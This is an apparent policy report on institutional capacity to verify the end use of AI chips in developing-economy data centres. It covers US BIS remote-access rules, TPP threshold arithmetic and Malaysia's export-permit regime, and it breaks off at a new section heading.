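# Institutional capacity to verify the end use of AI chips in developing-economy data centres

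## What end-use verification of AI chips involves

End-use verification is the part of export control that comes after the sale. A government, or someone acting for it, checks that the goods are where the exporter declared they would be, that the declared party holds them, and that the declared users are using them for the declared purposes. AI chips are a recent and awkward addition to the goods that need such checks. The term covers high-performance processors that exceed the performance limits in export rules, and servers containing them. The chips are used in data centres, which are large buildings that supply power, cooling and network links to racks of computers. Many new data centres are in countries that neither design the chips nor write the rules about them.

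An AI chip does many simple calculations at once, and training or running a large AI model consists mostly of such calculations. Export rules measure a chip mainly by its total processing performance (TPP), which is the number of operations it does per second, in trillions, multiplied by the bit length of the operation. A chip that does 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers has a TPP of 16,000. In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the United States Commerce Department agency that writes and enforces export rules, eased its policy on sales to China of chips with a TPP below 21,000 and a memory bandwidth below 6,500 gigabytes a second. The rule (Federal Register, 2026) gives the Nvidia H200 and the AMD MI325X as examples.

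The restrictions on China go back to October 2022, and Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's note to clients, describes an uneven expansion since then. The official reason is mainly military. BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), the rule that took effect on 19 November 2026, lists weapons of mass destruction, advanced conventional weapons, cyber-espionage and disinformation among the things that advanced models could help an adversary with. (It writes "SI", for super intelligence, where others write "AI".)

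Under the January rule, exporters in the United States who meet certain conditions can get case-by-case review for H200s bound for buyers in China. Buyers elsewhere whose parent company is headquartered in China still face a presumption of denial. As the rule is written, a Chinese company may therefore have a better chance of getting a licence for chips going to Shanghai than for chips going to Kuala Lumpur.

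Data centres in third countries matter because they offer a way round the restrictions and because there are many to monitor. Malaysia has attracted nearly US$100 billion of data-centre investment since 2021, according to CNA's *Malaysia says data centres must comply with US AI chip rules* (2026). Malaysiakini's *Malaysia seeks US clarification on AI chip restrictions, probes alleged re-exports* (2026) reports that the country had 117 approved projects in November 2026.

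### Smuggling and remote access

Diversion means moving a chip, or its use, to a party or place the export rules do not allow. In hardware smuggling, a server arrives in a permitted country with its papers in order, and someone then sends it on to China under a false description or through another intermediary.

Estimates of how many AI chips are diverted are rough because nobody keeps a count. Epoch AI, a research group, added up allegations of diverted or missing chips and estimated the total at almost 300,000 "H100 equivalents" by the end of 2025 (the H100 is an earlier Nvidia chip, used here as a unit of computing power). That is about a quarter of the computing power that China is thought to have imported legally or made itself. Most of the allegations remain unproven in court, and Epoch AI treats its total as neither an upper nor a lower bound. An older estimate, in CNAS's *New Paper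 Warns AI Chip Smuggling to China...* (2025), ranged from 10,000 to several hundred thousand chips for 2024 alone.

With remote access, an engineer in Shenzhen can use chips in a Malaysian server without possessing them, usually as the customer of a cloud company. Customs officers have nothing to intercept, and an inspector who visits will find every chip in its rack. The November 2026 rule requires a licence for large-scale supply of this kind to companies with a Chinese parent. The Institute for Security and Technology's *A Changing Export Control Landscape* (2026) observes that restrictions on remote access shift export control from blocking particular shipments to managing the accumulation and use of computing power over time. Regulators therefore cannot rely on a single decision at the border, because a rented server can change users every week.

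### The path of one server

A server with eight AI chips might end up in a data centre in southern Malaysia and train a model for a company elsewhere. This example is invented, but each step in it is ordinary.

Nvidia sells chips to server builders such as Super Micro, Dell, Lenovo, Gigabyte and HPE. The builder assembles the server, knows its serial numbers, and sells it either directly to the final customer or to a distributor. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) names only three major distributors, TD Synnex, Ingram Micro and Arrow Electronics, which typically sell through smaller resellers scattered around the world. Each sale produces a purchase order and an invoice, which the buyer and seller hold. At some point the customer also signs an end-use statement declaring who will use the goods and for what, but an exporter several sales removed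 from the customer has to take much of it on trust.

Before the server leaves the United States, the exporter or its freight forwarder files the shipment's details electronically. BIS, the Census Bureau and American customs can read that filing, but it is not public, so a regulator in the receiving country would have to ask for it. The carrier issues an air waybill or a bill of lading. When the server arrives, the importer declares its description, value and tariff code to the local customs service. Tariff codes generally group AI servers with other computers. The importer may be a trading company that does not plan to operate the server itself.

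The next party is the tenant, a company that rents space and power in a data centre and installs its own servers. The tenant has the delivery log and the inventory. Its landlord has the lease, the electricity readings and the entry records, but may not know what hardware the tenant has installed. If the tenant is a cloud provider that rents out its servers, only its own accounts show who the customers are and how much computing each one bought.

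That customer may be a small local company owned by a holding company in the British Virgin Islands, which is itself owned by another in Hong Kong. Gerald Mako, a research affiliate of the Cambridge Central Asia Forum, writes in Fulcrum's *The US-China AI Chip War* that such structures change through mergers and internal reorganisation, and that local regulators and data-centre operators often lack reliable, current information about them. Yet United States rules treat subsidiaries according to where the company at the top, the ultimate parent, has its headquarters.

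Most of the records exist, but a dozen different parties hold them. The regulator in the host state (the country where the data centre stands) may start with little more than a customs declaration and a building permit.

US oversight also has gaps. Avellar and Grunewald point out that licence applications and export filings show cumulative shipments, not what is on a site today. The general record-keeping rule does not require inventory logs, although data centres in one special BIS authorisation programme must keep them and report twice a year. BIS requires exporters to trace end users down the supply chain, but C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026) finds that enforcement gaps remain and calls for stronger checks on intermediaries. Nvidia or a server builder is not liable for what happens after a reseller sells the chips on, unless it had "knowledge" that the reseller meant to divert them.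 However, warning signs create a duty to ask, and an exporter may not deliberately avoid finding out.

### Four questions for a verifier

Verifying end use across a country requires establishing how many AI chips are there, where they are, who owns them, who uses them, and for what. Institutional capacity here means the legal powers, records, trained staff, access and tools that a regulator needs to establish these facts.

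| Question | Power and access | Record | Skill | Tool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| How many chips are there? | Require declarations of chips imported, installed, moved and scrapped; enter and count | A current register by serial number | Telling AI servers from ordinary ones; sampling; spotting dummies | Inventory database; a test that a chip is genuine and running |
| Where are they? | Visit without notice; require notice of any move | Delivery, rack and removal logs tied to an address | Matching shipping papers to what stands in the racks | Site visits, live video, location signals from the chip |
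| Who owns them? | Compel disclosure of parents and owners, including foreign ones | Title papers, leases, up-to-date company filings | Corporate and financial investigation | Ownership databases; exchanges with foreign registries |
| Who uses them, and for what? | Demand customer records from tenants and cloud providers | Customer identities, contracts, bills, access logs | Reading cloud records; telling one kind of computing job from another | Audits of computing supplied; usage monitoring |

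An inspector can confirm that the right chips are present only with a list of the chips that should be there, although a building plainly too small for the declared number is reason enough to investigate. A serial number on a sticker does not prove that the right chip is present. In a 2026 indictment that Avellar and Grunewald describe, American prosecutors alleged that men affiliated with Super Micro had staged non-working replicas, complete with labels and serial numbers, in place of servers already shipped to China. Location is easier to cover with a reporting duty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes that large computing providers tell domestic regulators where their AI data centres are. That would give a regulator the address of each data centre but not the number of chips there.

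Verifying ownership can involve several parties. A landlord owns the building, a tenant or its lender may own the server, and an ultimate parent controls the tenant. Behind the parent there may be a beneficial owner, the natural person who ultimately owns or controls it. The rules that determine which of these a regulator needs to identify keep changing. The Entity List is BIS's list of parties to whom exports need a licence that it usually refuses. In September 2025 BIS issued a rule that extended such limits to affiliates of certain listed firms, and then suspended it. BIS's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026) continues the suspension through 10 January 2027. A ministry designing an ownership register now therefore cannot be certain which corporate links the register will have to show next year.

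The question about users is the hardest. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) proposes that cloud providers verify the identity of large customers, as banks do, and log what each one uses. The January 2026 rule is a partial precedent. It requires applicants for a licence to sell H200-class chips to China to list remote users located in, or with an ultimate parent in, China and seven other places. Usage logs can show how much each account used, but not who is behind it, which leads back to the ownership problem, and they may reveal little about purpose. Purpose can matter legally because the November rule exempts the recommender systems of online shops and social media companies. A verifier may therefore have to distinguish a shopping site's software from the training of an advanced model on identical chips.

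The available methods are weakest at checking end use. Avellar and Grunewald assess six ways of checking location and rate three as highly effective. They offer two ways of checking end use. They give a low rating to comparing a customer's declared use with its line of business, and a medium rating to auditing how much computing a cloud provider has supplied to whom. Nobody yet uses such audits for export control. These ratings are Avellar and Grunewald's own judgements, and they cover methods that could start within about a year. If they are roughly right, a regulator that adopted the best of these methods would be much better placed to catch smuggling than to catch remote access.

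### Host-state law and supplier-state rules

Avellar and Grunewald assign the checking to BIS, exporters, or auditors whom BIS would accredit. They leave out host-state regulators, which is understandable because the rules are American. The United States is the supplier state here, meaning the country whose export rules still apply to the chip after it is shipped abroad.

United States export controls can continue to apply to an AI chip after its first sale. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 authorises the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) to regulate exports, re-exports (sending a chip from one foreign country to another) and in-country transfers (passing it to a new holder or use within one country). Morrison Foerster explains that the new control on data centres also covers a later change of use, whether or not the chip's holder took part in the original sale. A Thai firm that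 buys a used server from a Malaysian firm can therefore be subject to United States rules even if it has never dealt with an American company.

BIS cannot enter a foreign data centre on its own authority. It can fine a foreign firm or put it on the Entity List, and the Justice Department can seek an indictment and ask for extradition. Tracing chips through foreign companies requires access to their books and perhaps their premises, which Avellar and Grunewald think may be impractical without formal cooperation between governments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) argues more generally that export controls assume someone can verify end use and detect diversion after the sale, but provide no means of doing either.

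The host state has customs officers, police and the authority to license data centres, but it applies its own law. A national strategic trade law governs the export, transit and brokering of goods with military or weapons uses. It may not cover a server that arrives lawfully, stays in the country and is rented to a customer abroad. Malaysia has required permits for exports of American AI chips since July 2025. In November 2026 it was still considering a law that would let the government monitor data centres and their use of chips, according to AsiaOne's *Malaysia weighs law to monitor data centre operations, chips use* (2026). Without such a law, conduct that breaks United States rules may be legal locally, in which case the local regulator has no offence to investigate.

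The host government still has a strong reason to check how the chips are used. BIS promises to watch for countries that tolerate evasion of the November rule, and is considering consequences that include import restrictions, new licence requirements and a lower standing in the export control system.

### The countries compared and the claim under test

"Developing economy" here follows the International Monetary Fund's (IMF) classification. Its *Statistical Appendix* (2026) lists Malaysia, Thailand, Indonesia, the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia among 154 emerging market and developing economies, and Singapore among 43 advanced ones. The IMF says the division isn't based on strict criteria, and the larger group is mixed. All five countries are in its middle-income category rather than its low-income one, and all but Indonesia are net creditors to the rest of the world. Lack of money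 alone is therefore unlikely to explain much of any weakness in their capacity to verify end use, especially in the Gulf. Singapore serves as the comparison because it is a rich state with an established export control system that deals with the same chips and many of the same intermediaries.

Mako argues in a 2026 Fulcrum essay that for many of these governments "the real constraint is not political will but institutional capacity". He says several Southeast Asian regulators still lack the expertise and resources to trace layered ownership and monitor end use across fast-growing data centres. He supports this with a brief comparison of three countries: Malaysia moved quickest, with its permit requirement; Thailand is more exposed, after allegations in May 2026 against a Bangkok firm tied to the national AI programme; and Singapore has the stronger compliance system. He gives no figures for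 staff, budgets or inspections.

The claim is plausible but less clear-cut than it looks, because legal powers are part of capacity and governments can usually obtain powers they want badly enough. A country with no right to inspect its data centres may lack the capacity because it lacked the will. Better evidence for Mako would be a regulator that inspects data centres and still cannot find out whose jobs the chips are running.

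## The United States rule of November 2026

BIS's interim final rule on remote access took effect on 19 November 2026 and attached legal consequences to whose jobs a chip is running. An interim final rule binds at once, while the agency is still taking comments (here until 19 January 2027). The rule created two licence requirements that matter to host states. The data-centre licence applies worldwide, to chips for any data centre that supplies a large amount of computing power to companies run from China or certain other countries. The country licence applies to AI chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, even when no Chinese company is involved, although American companies are exempt.

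BIS did not write the text of the rule. Its press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), credits the Treasury and the National Security Council. Stan (2026), in *US curbs China's remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres*, quotes a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations who had never seen that happen before. The text raises many questions, and the officials who answer exporters will therefore be interpreting a rule that others drafted.

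### What triggers the data-centre licence

An exporter must apply for the data-centre licence if it has "knowledge" that the chips will go to a data centre supplying more than 12,000,000 TPP to or for companies that are headquartered, or whose ultimate parent is headquartered, in Macau or Country Group D:5. That group is BIS's list of countries under a United States arms embargo, and it includes China. Morrison Foerster notes that Hong Kong counts as part of China for this purpose.

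BIS will decide applications case by case. As written, this is less strict than the presumption of denial that still applies to Chinese-owned buyers outside China under the January rule in the Federal Register. A Chinese group's Malaysian subsidiary may now have a better chance of renting H200-class chips in bulk than of buying them.

The duty to apply can arise years after the sale, without any chip moving. Suppose a data centre in Johor buys 1,000 H100s to serve a Malaysian bank, the bank leaves, and the operator fills the empty capacity with jobs from the subsidiary of a Shenzhen company. That change of use is an in-country transfer, and BIS requires whoever makes the transfer, whether the owner, the operator or someone else, to apply. The duty holds even if a Taiwanese firm built the servers. American export rules usually do not cover a foreign-made product whose controlled American content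 is below a set share, but Morrison Foerster points out that re-exporters cannot rely on that exemption here.

BIS expects data centres, exporters and foreign chip factories to carry out "robust due diligence" on their customers, covering any direct or indirect ownership or control by persons in the listed places. This goes further than the test for whether a licence is required. For example, a customer headquartered in Singapore with a 15 per cent Chinese shareholder probably falls outside the licence requirement, but an operator that never asked about the shareholder has still not done the diligence BIS describes.

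Data centres that were already above the threshold before the rule came out have 90 days to obtain a licence or "face future export restrictions". AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a digest of work by a chip-research firm, puts that deadline at 17 February 2027 and gives 21 December 2026 as the last day for completing shipments already on their way. Because the restrictions would affect future supplies, they should worry an operator in the middle of an expansion more than one that already has all the chips it wants.

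### How many chips make 12,000,000 TPP

An H100 does about 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, and multiplying 989 by 16 gives a TPP of about 15,800. A government quota in the abandoned Diffusion Rule of January 2025 implies the same figure. It allowed each of many countries 790,000,000 TPP, which Perkins Coie's *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* equates to roughly 50,000 high-end chips, or 15,800 each. Dividing 12,000,000 by 15,800 gives 759.5, so the 760th H100 takes the total over 12,000,000. The same count applies to the H200, which has more memory but the same computing speed.

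According to Nvidia's specifications, the B200, a chip from the next generation, Blackwell, performs 4,500 trillion 8-bit operations a second. This gives it a TPP of 36,000 and a threshold of 334 chips. Nvidia often advertises speeds "with sparsity", a shortcut that skips some of the zeros in a calculation and doubles the figure, but TPP uses the figure without it. A regulator who used the sparsity figure by mistake would calculate a TPP of 72,000 per chip and conclude that 167 chips were enough to reach the threshold.

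| Hardware | TPP per unit | Units needed to exceed 12,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| H100 chip | 15,800 | 760 |
| Server with eight H100s | 126,400 | 95 |
| B200 chip | 36,000 | 334 |
| Server with eight B200s | 288,000 | 42 |
| GB200 rack with 72 Blackwell chips | 2,880,000 | 5 |

These are small installations. An eight-chip H100 server draws about 10 kilowatts at full load, so 95 of them need roughly one megawatt before cooling, whereas large AI sites draw hundreds of megawatts. Five GB200 racks fit in part of one row and would pass through customs as five large crates. A landlord could not tell from a whole building's electricity meter that a tenant had crossed the threshold.

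TPP also takes no account of how long anyone uses the chips. It measures only how fast they can calculate, so a customer with 700 H100s is below the threshold whether it keeps them for a week or for two years. The same customer could rent 700 from each of three unconnected operators. Each operator would correctly report that the customer was below the threshold, and only somebody with all three customer lists could see that it had 2,100 chips. Training one model across sites without a fast connection is hard, which limits the harm, but running finished models or separate experiments across them is not.

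### Linked sites and shared clusters

An operator must add up the TPP it supplies to a customer from linked sites. Morrison Foerster describes "linked data centres" as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. If a company has one hall in Johor and another in Batam, across the strait in Indonesia, and each gives 400 H100s to the same Chinese-owned customer, each hall supplies 6,320,000 TPP and the pair supplies 12,640,000. The halls need a licence for this supply only if they are linked. Malaysia's regulator would have to know about a contract performed partly in Indonesia to tell whether the requirement applies.

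Counting gets harder when customers share one cluster, as they do in most clouds. A hypothetical operator has 2,000 H100s. A subsidiary of a Chinese company has reserved 500 of them, which total 7,900,000 TPP. A subsidiary of a second, unrelated Chinese company has 300. A Malaysian reseller has 400 and rents them to its own customers, and local firms use the remaining 800.

The two Chinese-owned customers' 800 chips total 12,640,000 TPP, which is above the threshold, but neither customer reaches it alone. BIS's explanation refers to computing power for "an entity" with a parent in a listed place, while Morrison Foerster's summary refers to "companies". A cautious operator will read the threshold as a total for all such customers and apply for the licence, but one with thinner margins may prefer to apply the threshold to each customer separately.

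The BIS rule covers "direct or indirect access", so the operator must also find out who uses the chips it supplies to the reseller. If the reseller has passed 260 of its 400 chips to the Chinese company that already reserves 500 directly, that company has 760 and exceeds the threshold by itself. The operator can learn this only by asking the reseller, which has a commercial reason not to share its customer list.

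Reservations may also understate what a customer can use. Cloud software often lets customers borrow idle chips at night, so a tenant with 500 reserved might reach 900. A monthly average would hide such peaks. A customer that used 1,500 H100s for ten days and none for the next twenty would average 500, but would have had 23,700,000 TPP during those ten days. Since Morrison Foerster describes the control as applying when access exceeds the threshold, the safe figure is probably the largest number of chips that the relevant customers could use at the same moment. The firm says industry should send BIS comments on the threshold and the mechanics of aggregation in particular. It also suggests that operators with several sites consider keeping the computing for Chinese-owned customers separate from the rest, which would make the chips easier to count and the count easier for an inspector to check.

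The exception for commercial recommender systems complicates the calculation again. These systems choose which products a shopper sees or which video plays next, and BIS considers them less of a threat to national security. If the customer with 500 chips uses 200 of them to recommend products, the operator would presumably want to deduct 3,160,000 TPP. But the evidence for the split is in the customer's software, and the customer can change the split overnight.

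### Headquarters and the 50 per cent rule

The headquarters test predates this rule. Since 17 November 2023, BIS has required a licence to send advanced chips to any company outside the United States with a parent in a D:5 country or Macau. In January 2025 the Diffusion Rule moved that requirement, for the most powerful chips, into a new worldwide licence requirement. Four months later BIS announced that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule, which left it unclear to exporters whether the headquarters requirement still applied. A year later, in its *Guidance Regarding Enforcement of License Requirements for Advanced Computing Items* (2026), dated 31 May, BIS confirmed that the requirement had applied throughout.

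As a side effect, the move made the requirement stricter, according to *BIS's new enforcement guidance clarifies license requirement for exports*, a note by the law firm Hogan Lovells. The 2023 version applied only if the exporter had "knowledge" of the buyer's parentage. In its new place in the regulations, the requirement carries strict liability, so an honest mistake is still a violation. The data-centre licence has kept the knowledge test. In a country such as Japan, where the new country licence does not apply, a distributor that sells servers to a Japanese company with a concealed Chinese parent can break the law without knowing it. If it sells the same servers to a Japanese-owned cloud company that rents them in bulk to the concealed subsidiary, it breaks the law only if it knew or had strong reason to know. Sellers there therefore have a reason to investigate the owner of the servers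 more carefully than the users. In Malaysia and the other four named countries, both sales would need a country licence anyway.

The affiliates rule of September 2025 uses a different test, under which a company counts as being on the Entity List if listed parties together own 50 per cent or more of it. BIS first suspended the rule until 9 November 2026 (Federal Register, 2025) and then extended the suspension into January 2027, so the rule was not in force when the remote-access rule arrived.

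The two tests cover different companies. A Bangkok firm wholly owned by a Shanghai retailer meets the headquarters test, but the affiliates rule would not cover it unless the retailer, or an owner further up the chain, were on the Entity List. If three Chinese companies on the Entity List each held 20 per cent of a Jakarta firm and an Indonesian founder held the rest, the affiliates rule would add the three stakes together and cover the firm at 60 per cent. The headquarters test might well not cover it, because no single shareholder is obviously a parent. A third firm, with Chinese founders who have moved the head office to Singapore and no investors on the Entity List, might fall outside both tests.

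The headquarters test and the 50 per cent rule require a regulator to collect different evidence. For the headquarters test, it needs evidence of which company is at the top and where its managers actually work, and a nominal office in Singapore does not settle that. For the 50 per cent rule, it needs a complete list of shareholders at every level, with percentages, to check against a list of names that BIS keeps changing. A company registry that records only direct shareholders does not provide enough information for either test.

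### How renting became a matter for export control

BIS long held that renting out computing power was not an export. It said so in advisory opinions in January 2009 and 2014, according to Wiley's law firm alert *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). The position followed from a definition of "export" that officials designed for physical shipments and equipment on the customer's premises, as Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* explains. Under that reading, a data centre in a third country needed no licence to serve a Chinese customer.

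The Biden administration's Diffusion Rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*, tried to control the spread of computing power by sorting countries into tiers and limiting how many chips went where. It also controlled the weights of certain advanced AI models (the numbers a model learns in training). The quota of 790,000,000 TPP for a single country was about 66 times the present threshold for a single data centre, and a country subject to it could double it by giving the United States certain government-to-government assurances. The rule was never enforced, but enforcing it would mainly have meant counting chips as they crossed borders, which an ordinary export licensing system can do. The November rule requires finding out who is behind each large customer.

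When BIS dropped the Diffusion Rule in May 2025, it also gave exporters a list of warning signs. These included a buyer that had not bought such chips before the restrictions of October 2022, and a data centre that could not confirm it had the power, cooling and space to run what it had ordered. BIS warned in a companion statement that a supplier might need a licence if it knew that a Chinese party would use the chips to train models for weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence. This catch-all control applied to cloud providers only when they knew of a forbidden purpose, and it did not cover ordinary commercial training. *US reviews China's remote access to Nvidia chips* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that in August 2026 a US agency was studying how Chinese AI firms legally rented Nvidia chips abroad, after the Chinese model Kimi K3 had drawn attention to the practice.

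The November 2026 rule requires a licence to export, re-export or transfer a chip, and renting is the use that triggers the requirement. Press accounts tend to simplify this. AIAIAI.FYI, for example, describes the rule as treating remote access as an export. Wiley, more carefully, says that the rule on its face narrows the old position considerably but does not entirely overturn it. Nanos, Patel and Sherman (2026) observe in *No Red Flags* that a Chinese company may still lawfully build a data centre in the United States and use it from abroad, because no chip leaves the country. In principle, a Chinese laboratory could therefore use chips in Texas without the licence it would need in Johor.

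Lawyers most directly contest BIS's account of how the law applied before the rule. Morrison Foerster says the rule contains "significant but contestable assertions" about the legal status of earlier data-centre deployments that gave Chinese-headquartered companies remote access. Operators accused of unlawful deployments could cite two BIS opinions in their favour, and Wiley concludes that United States export controls did not bar data centres from providing such access before this rule. Congress has also been considering a Remote Access Security Act, which would give BIS authority to regulate remote access. A defendant could fairly argue that Congress would not need to grant this authority if BIS already had it.

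BIS offers a partial answer by calling the new control a "logical extension" of existing ones. The 2023 headquarters requirement already covered exports "for" companies with Chinese parents, so if an exporter shipped a thousand chips to a Malaysian firm whose only real customer was in Beijing, BIS could argue that the chips were for that customer from the start. That argument is much stronger for a data centre built to order for one Chinese tenant than for a public cloud with hundreds of customers, and a court may ask which kind of facility is involved.

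This matters a good deal for existing operators because American law forbids further dealings in goods involved in an export violation, including using, storing or servicing them. The May 2026 guidance does not itself require "bona fide" data-centre operators to stop using their chips, but that relief lasts only until further notice. If BIS's view of the past prevails, an operator may have to show who its customers were in 2024 as well as who they are now, and few host states have their own records of this.

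### The licence for five countries

The country licence requires far less investigation. Anyone shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil must apply for one, unless the recipient or its ultimate parent is headquartered in the United States. Stan reports that the exemption requires a monthly filing, and Morrison Foerster says the duty to report falls on the exporter, re-exporter or transferor. An American cloud company with a data centre in Malaysia can therefore receive chips without a country licence, but it would still need a data-centre licence to give a Chinese customer more than 12,000,000 TPP there. The Secretary of Commerce can add countries to these five after consulting either the Secretary of State or the president's national security adviser.

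Applications and monthly reports should give the US government a much better record of new chips entering these countries. They don't directly help the host governments, which would have to ask BIS for the data or collect their own. They also reveal little about chips that arrived before November.

In the rule's summary, BIS says it chose the five because of a "higher-than-normal risk of diversion", which it calls an "unacceptable risk" a few pages later. There is some public evidence for Southeast Asia. Nanos and colleagues, who work at the research firm SemiAnalysis, found that China reports importing 75 times more server value from Taiwan than Taiwan reports sending to China. Part of the gap arises because China records where goods were made and Taiwan records where it ships them, but its size still suggests that many Taiwanese servers reach China through other places. For Indonesia and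 Malaysia, the average value per unit traded is $350,000 to $450,000, which is typical of AI servers and far above the price of ordinary ones. The tariff category includes both kinds, so the average cannot show how many AI chips were shipped, but it is still quite a good reason to examine the two countries more closely.

Suppliers reacted faster than regulators could. Nanos and colleagues relay reports that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to the four Southeast Asian countries, that Dell and Super Micro told customers there that they could not deliver existing orders, and that banks froze loans for related projects. AIAIAI.FYI cites a SemiAnalysis estimate that $12.58 billion of cloud business has been delayed or cancelled since the rule. Much of this is second-hand, from a firm that sells such data, and some shipments may resume once licences come through.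 The reports do fit what one would expect of companies that cannot readily tell safe customers from risky ones, which is to stop serving both for the time being.

Brazil is an unusual inclusion in the rule. The Brazilian Report's *Washington makes Brazil ask permission for AI chips* (2026) criticises BIS for never explaining why it included the country, and says the most likely reason is the construction at the port of Pecém, in the north-eastern state of Ceará. Souza's *Data center no Brasil*, a column for the financial site InfoMoney, makes the link explicit by saying that the data centre in Ceará is for ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, and that Brazil hopes to sell computing power abroad. C-Level Folha's *EUA incluem Brasil em lista de países com restrições para comprar chips* (2026) says the measure generally aims to keep advanced chips from Chinese companies that would train models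 on them.

The ByteDance explanation is an inference by journalists, but it would account for BIS's decision to name Brazil. If ByteDance itself bought the chips, the 2023 headquarters requirement would already apply. If a Brazilian company bought them and ran them for ByteDance, the data-centre licence would apply, except that BIS has exempted recommender systems, which TikTok's main product depends on. Naming Brazil would bring those chips under the country licence, which depends on where the chips are going and for which BIS describes no recommender exception. On this reading, "diversion" in Brazil's case means a Chinese company's expected use of a data centre still under construction, and has little to do with smuggling.

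Queiroz (2026), in *EUA restringem venda de chips ao Brasil*, stresses that the measure is not an embargo, but expects it to affect a supercomputer that Brazil's federal government plans to buy and private data centres that the Redata programme is meant to encourage. Even a Brazilian ministry with no Chinese partner may now have to wait for permission from the US government.

Governments outside the five are also at risk, because BIS threatens trade and licensing penalties against any country that "tolerates" evasion. Foreign persons who take part in evasion risk being placed on the Entity List or temporarily banned from receiving exports. A government's exposure depends largely on what counts as tolerating. A ministry that knows about a forbidden cluster and does nothing plainly tolerates it. US officials may take much the same view of a ministry that has never had the power to ask for a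 cloud company's customer list, and its best defence would be to show that it has tried to find out.

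## Malaysia: export permits without a register of imported chips

On 1 December 2026, Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, complained to parliament that Washington expected his officials to enforce its chip rules when "we don't even know who are importing these chips". According to The News International's *Malaysia asks US for Nvidia AI chip importers list* (2026), he had asked the United States for a list of importers. By then, Malaysia had controlled exports of AI chips for more than 16 months. The controls apply to chips leaving or passing through the country, and nobody has to tell permit officials when a chip arrives to stay.

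### A catch-all control on chips

Malaysia's Strategic Trade Act 2010 covers export, transit, brokering and transhipment (moving goods from one ship or aircraft to another en route). The Ministry of Investment, Trade and Industry (MITI) administers the Act through its Strategic Trade Secretariat, and an official called the Strategic Trade Controller can issue directives. Goods on the Act's list of strategic items always need a permit to leave the country. Section 12 adds a catch-all control for unlisted goods, which applies when the exporter knows or has reasonable grounds to suspect that the goods may help a weapons programme.

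On 14 July 2025 the Controller issued a directive, effective the same day, that brought AI chips under section 12. Exporters must notify the secretariat at least 30 days before sending the chips abroad or moving them through Malaysia. MITI (2025) scheduled a public briefing for 12 August to explain how the directive worked, one day before the earliest date a shipment could have met the notice period.

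Lawyers soon disagreed with MITI about who has to give notice. MITI's *Industry Guideline in Compliance to Directive of Strategic Trade Controller No.1/2025* instructs exporters to submit a form if a chip meets the technical specification, or if they cannot tell whether it does. The Malaysian law firm Rahmat Lim & Partners argues in *Malaysia implements export control measures on advanced AI chips* (2025) that on a plain reading the duty arises only when the exporter knows or suspects a link to weapons of mass destruction. Baker McKenzie, an international law firm, doubts whether MITI will scrutinise sales to Chinese technology companies that want the chips for ordinary AI applications, which is the case that matters most to Washington.

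Putting the chips on the strategic items list would have avoided the problem, because listed goods need a permit whatever their purpose. Malaysia updated that list on 2 June 2025, six weeks before the directive.

The narrower reading could make prosecution difficult. A trader who sent servers to a Chinese shopping site could argue that he had no reason to suspect a weapons programme and therefore no duty to notify anyone. MITI could reply that BIS publicly links advanced models to weapons of mass destruction, which ought to make any exporter suspicious, but that is a weak basis for a criminal case. Prosecutors might prefer to charge a smuggler with making a false customs declaration, which is an offence under the Customs Act 1967 regardless of how the cargo will be used.

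A person who knowingly breaks section 12 faces up to ten years in prison, a fine of up to RM10 million, or both. A company faces a fine of up to RM20 million. Those who acted unknowingly face half these maximum penalties. The maximum company fine is well below the RM50 million value of one shipment that customs intercepted in October 2026, although the smugglers also lose the servers.

### Which chips the directive covers and what exporters declare

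MITI took the technical definitions largely from the United States. Baker McKenzie notes that the main category, 3U090, mirrors the American category 3A090. 3U090 covers any chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more, and an H100 has more than three times that.

The definition also uses performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's silicon area in square millimetres. A chip with a TPP as low as 1,600 is covered by the directive if its density is at least 5.92. For example, a chip with a TPP of 2,000 is covered if it measures 300 square millimetres (a density of 6.7) but not if it measures 800 (a density of 2.5). This makes it harder for a manufacturer to avoid the control by dividing one large processor into several small ones. A second band, with lower density limits, covers somewhat weaker chips. Chips with a TPP below 4,800 are exempt if the manufacturer neither designed nor marketed them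 for data centres.

Category 4U090 extends the control to computers that contain such chips, since most of the chips are shipped inside computers. Further categories keep the same hardware under control when it also counts as another type of product, such as encryption equipment. MITI's public statement referred to American chips, but Rahmat Lim & Partners point out that the directive applies wherever a chip was made.

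The exporter fills in an AI Chip Assessment form and emails it to the secretariat. It has to give:

- the chip's model, manufacturer and country of origin, and the number of units;
- the end user's name, country and address, and whether it is a military body or under sanctions;
- the intended use, with a description;
- the ports, dates, carrier and final destination.

The exporter must also state whether the country of origin has authorised the re-export. The secretariat then emails the exporter to say whether the shipment needs a permit. Baker McKenzie says that a permit application must include the country of origin's licence. For American chips, MITI can therefore rely partly on BIS's earlier judgement of the buyer. A company with an internal compliance programme may apply for one permit to cover several shipments.

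The form has no fields for serial numbers, the end user's parent company, or the Malaysian data centre that previously held the chips. Without serial numbers, the secretariat may learn that 80 servers are going to Vietnam but could not later match them with servers that turned up in Shenzhen.

In its guideline, MITI asks exporters to watch for warning signs, including shell companies, large orders from new firms and goods bound for a free zone with no clear onward destination. Another is an unusually high number of chips for a data centre without a clear purpose. MITI would struggle to apply this test itself because it does not know how many chips each data centre has.

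### Chips that stay in the country

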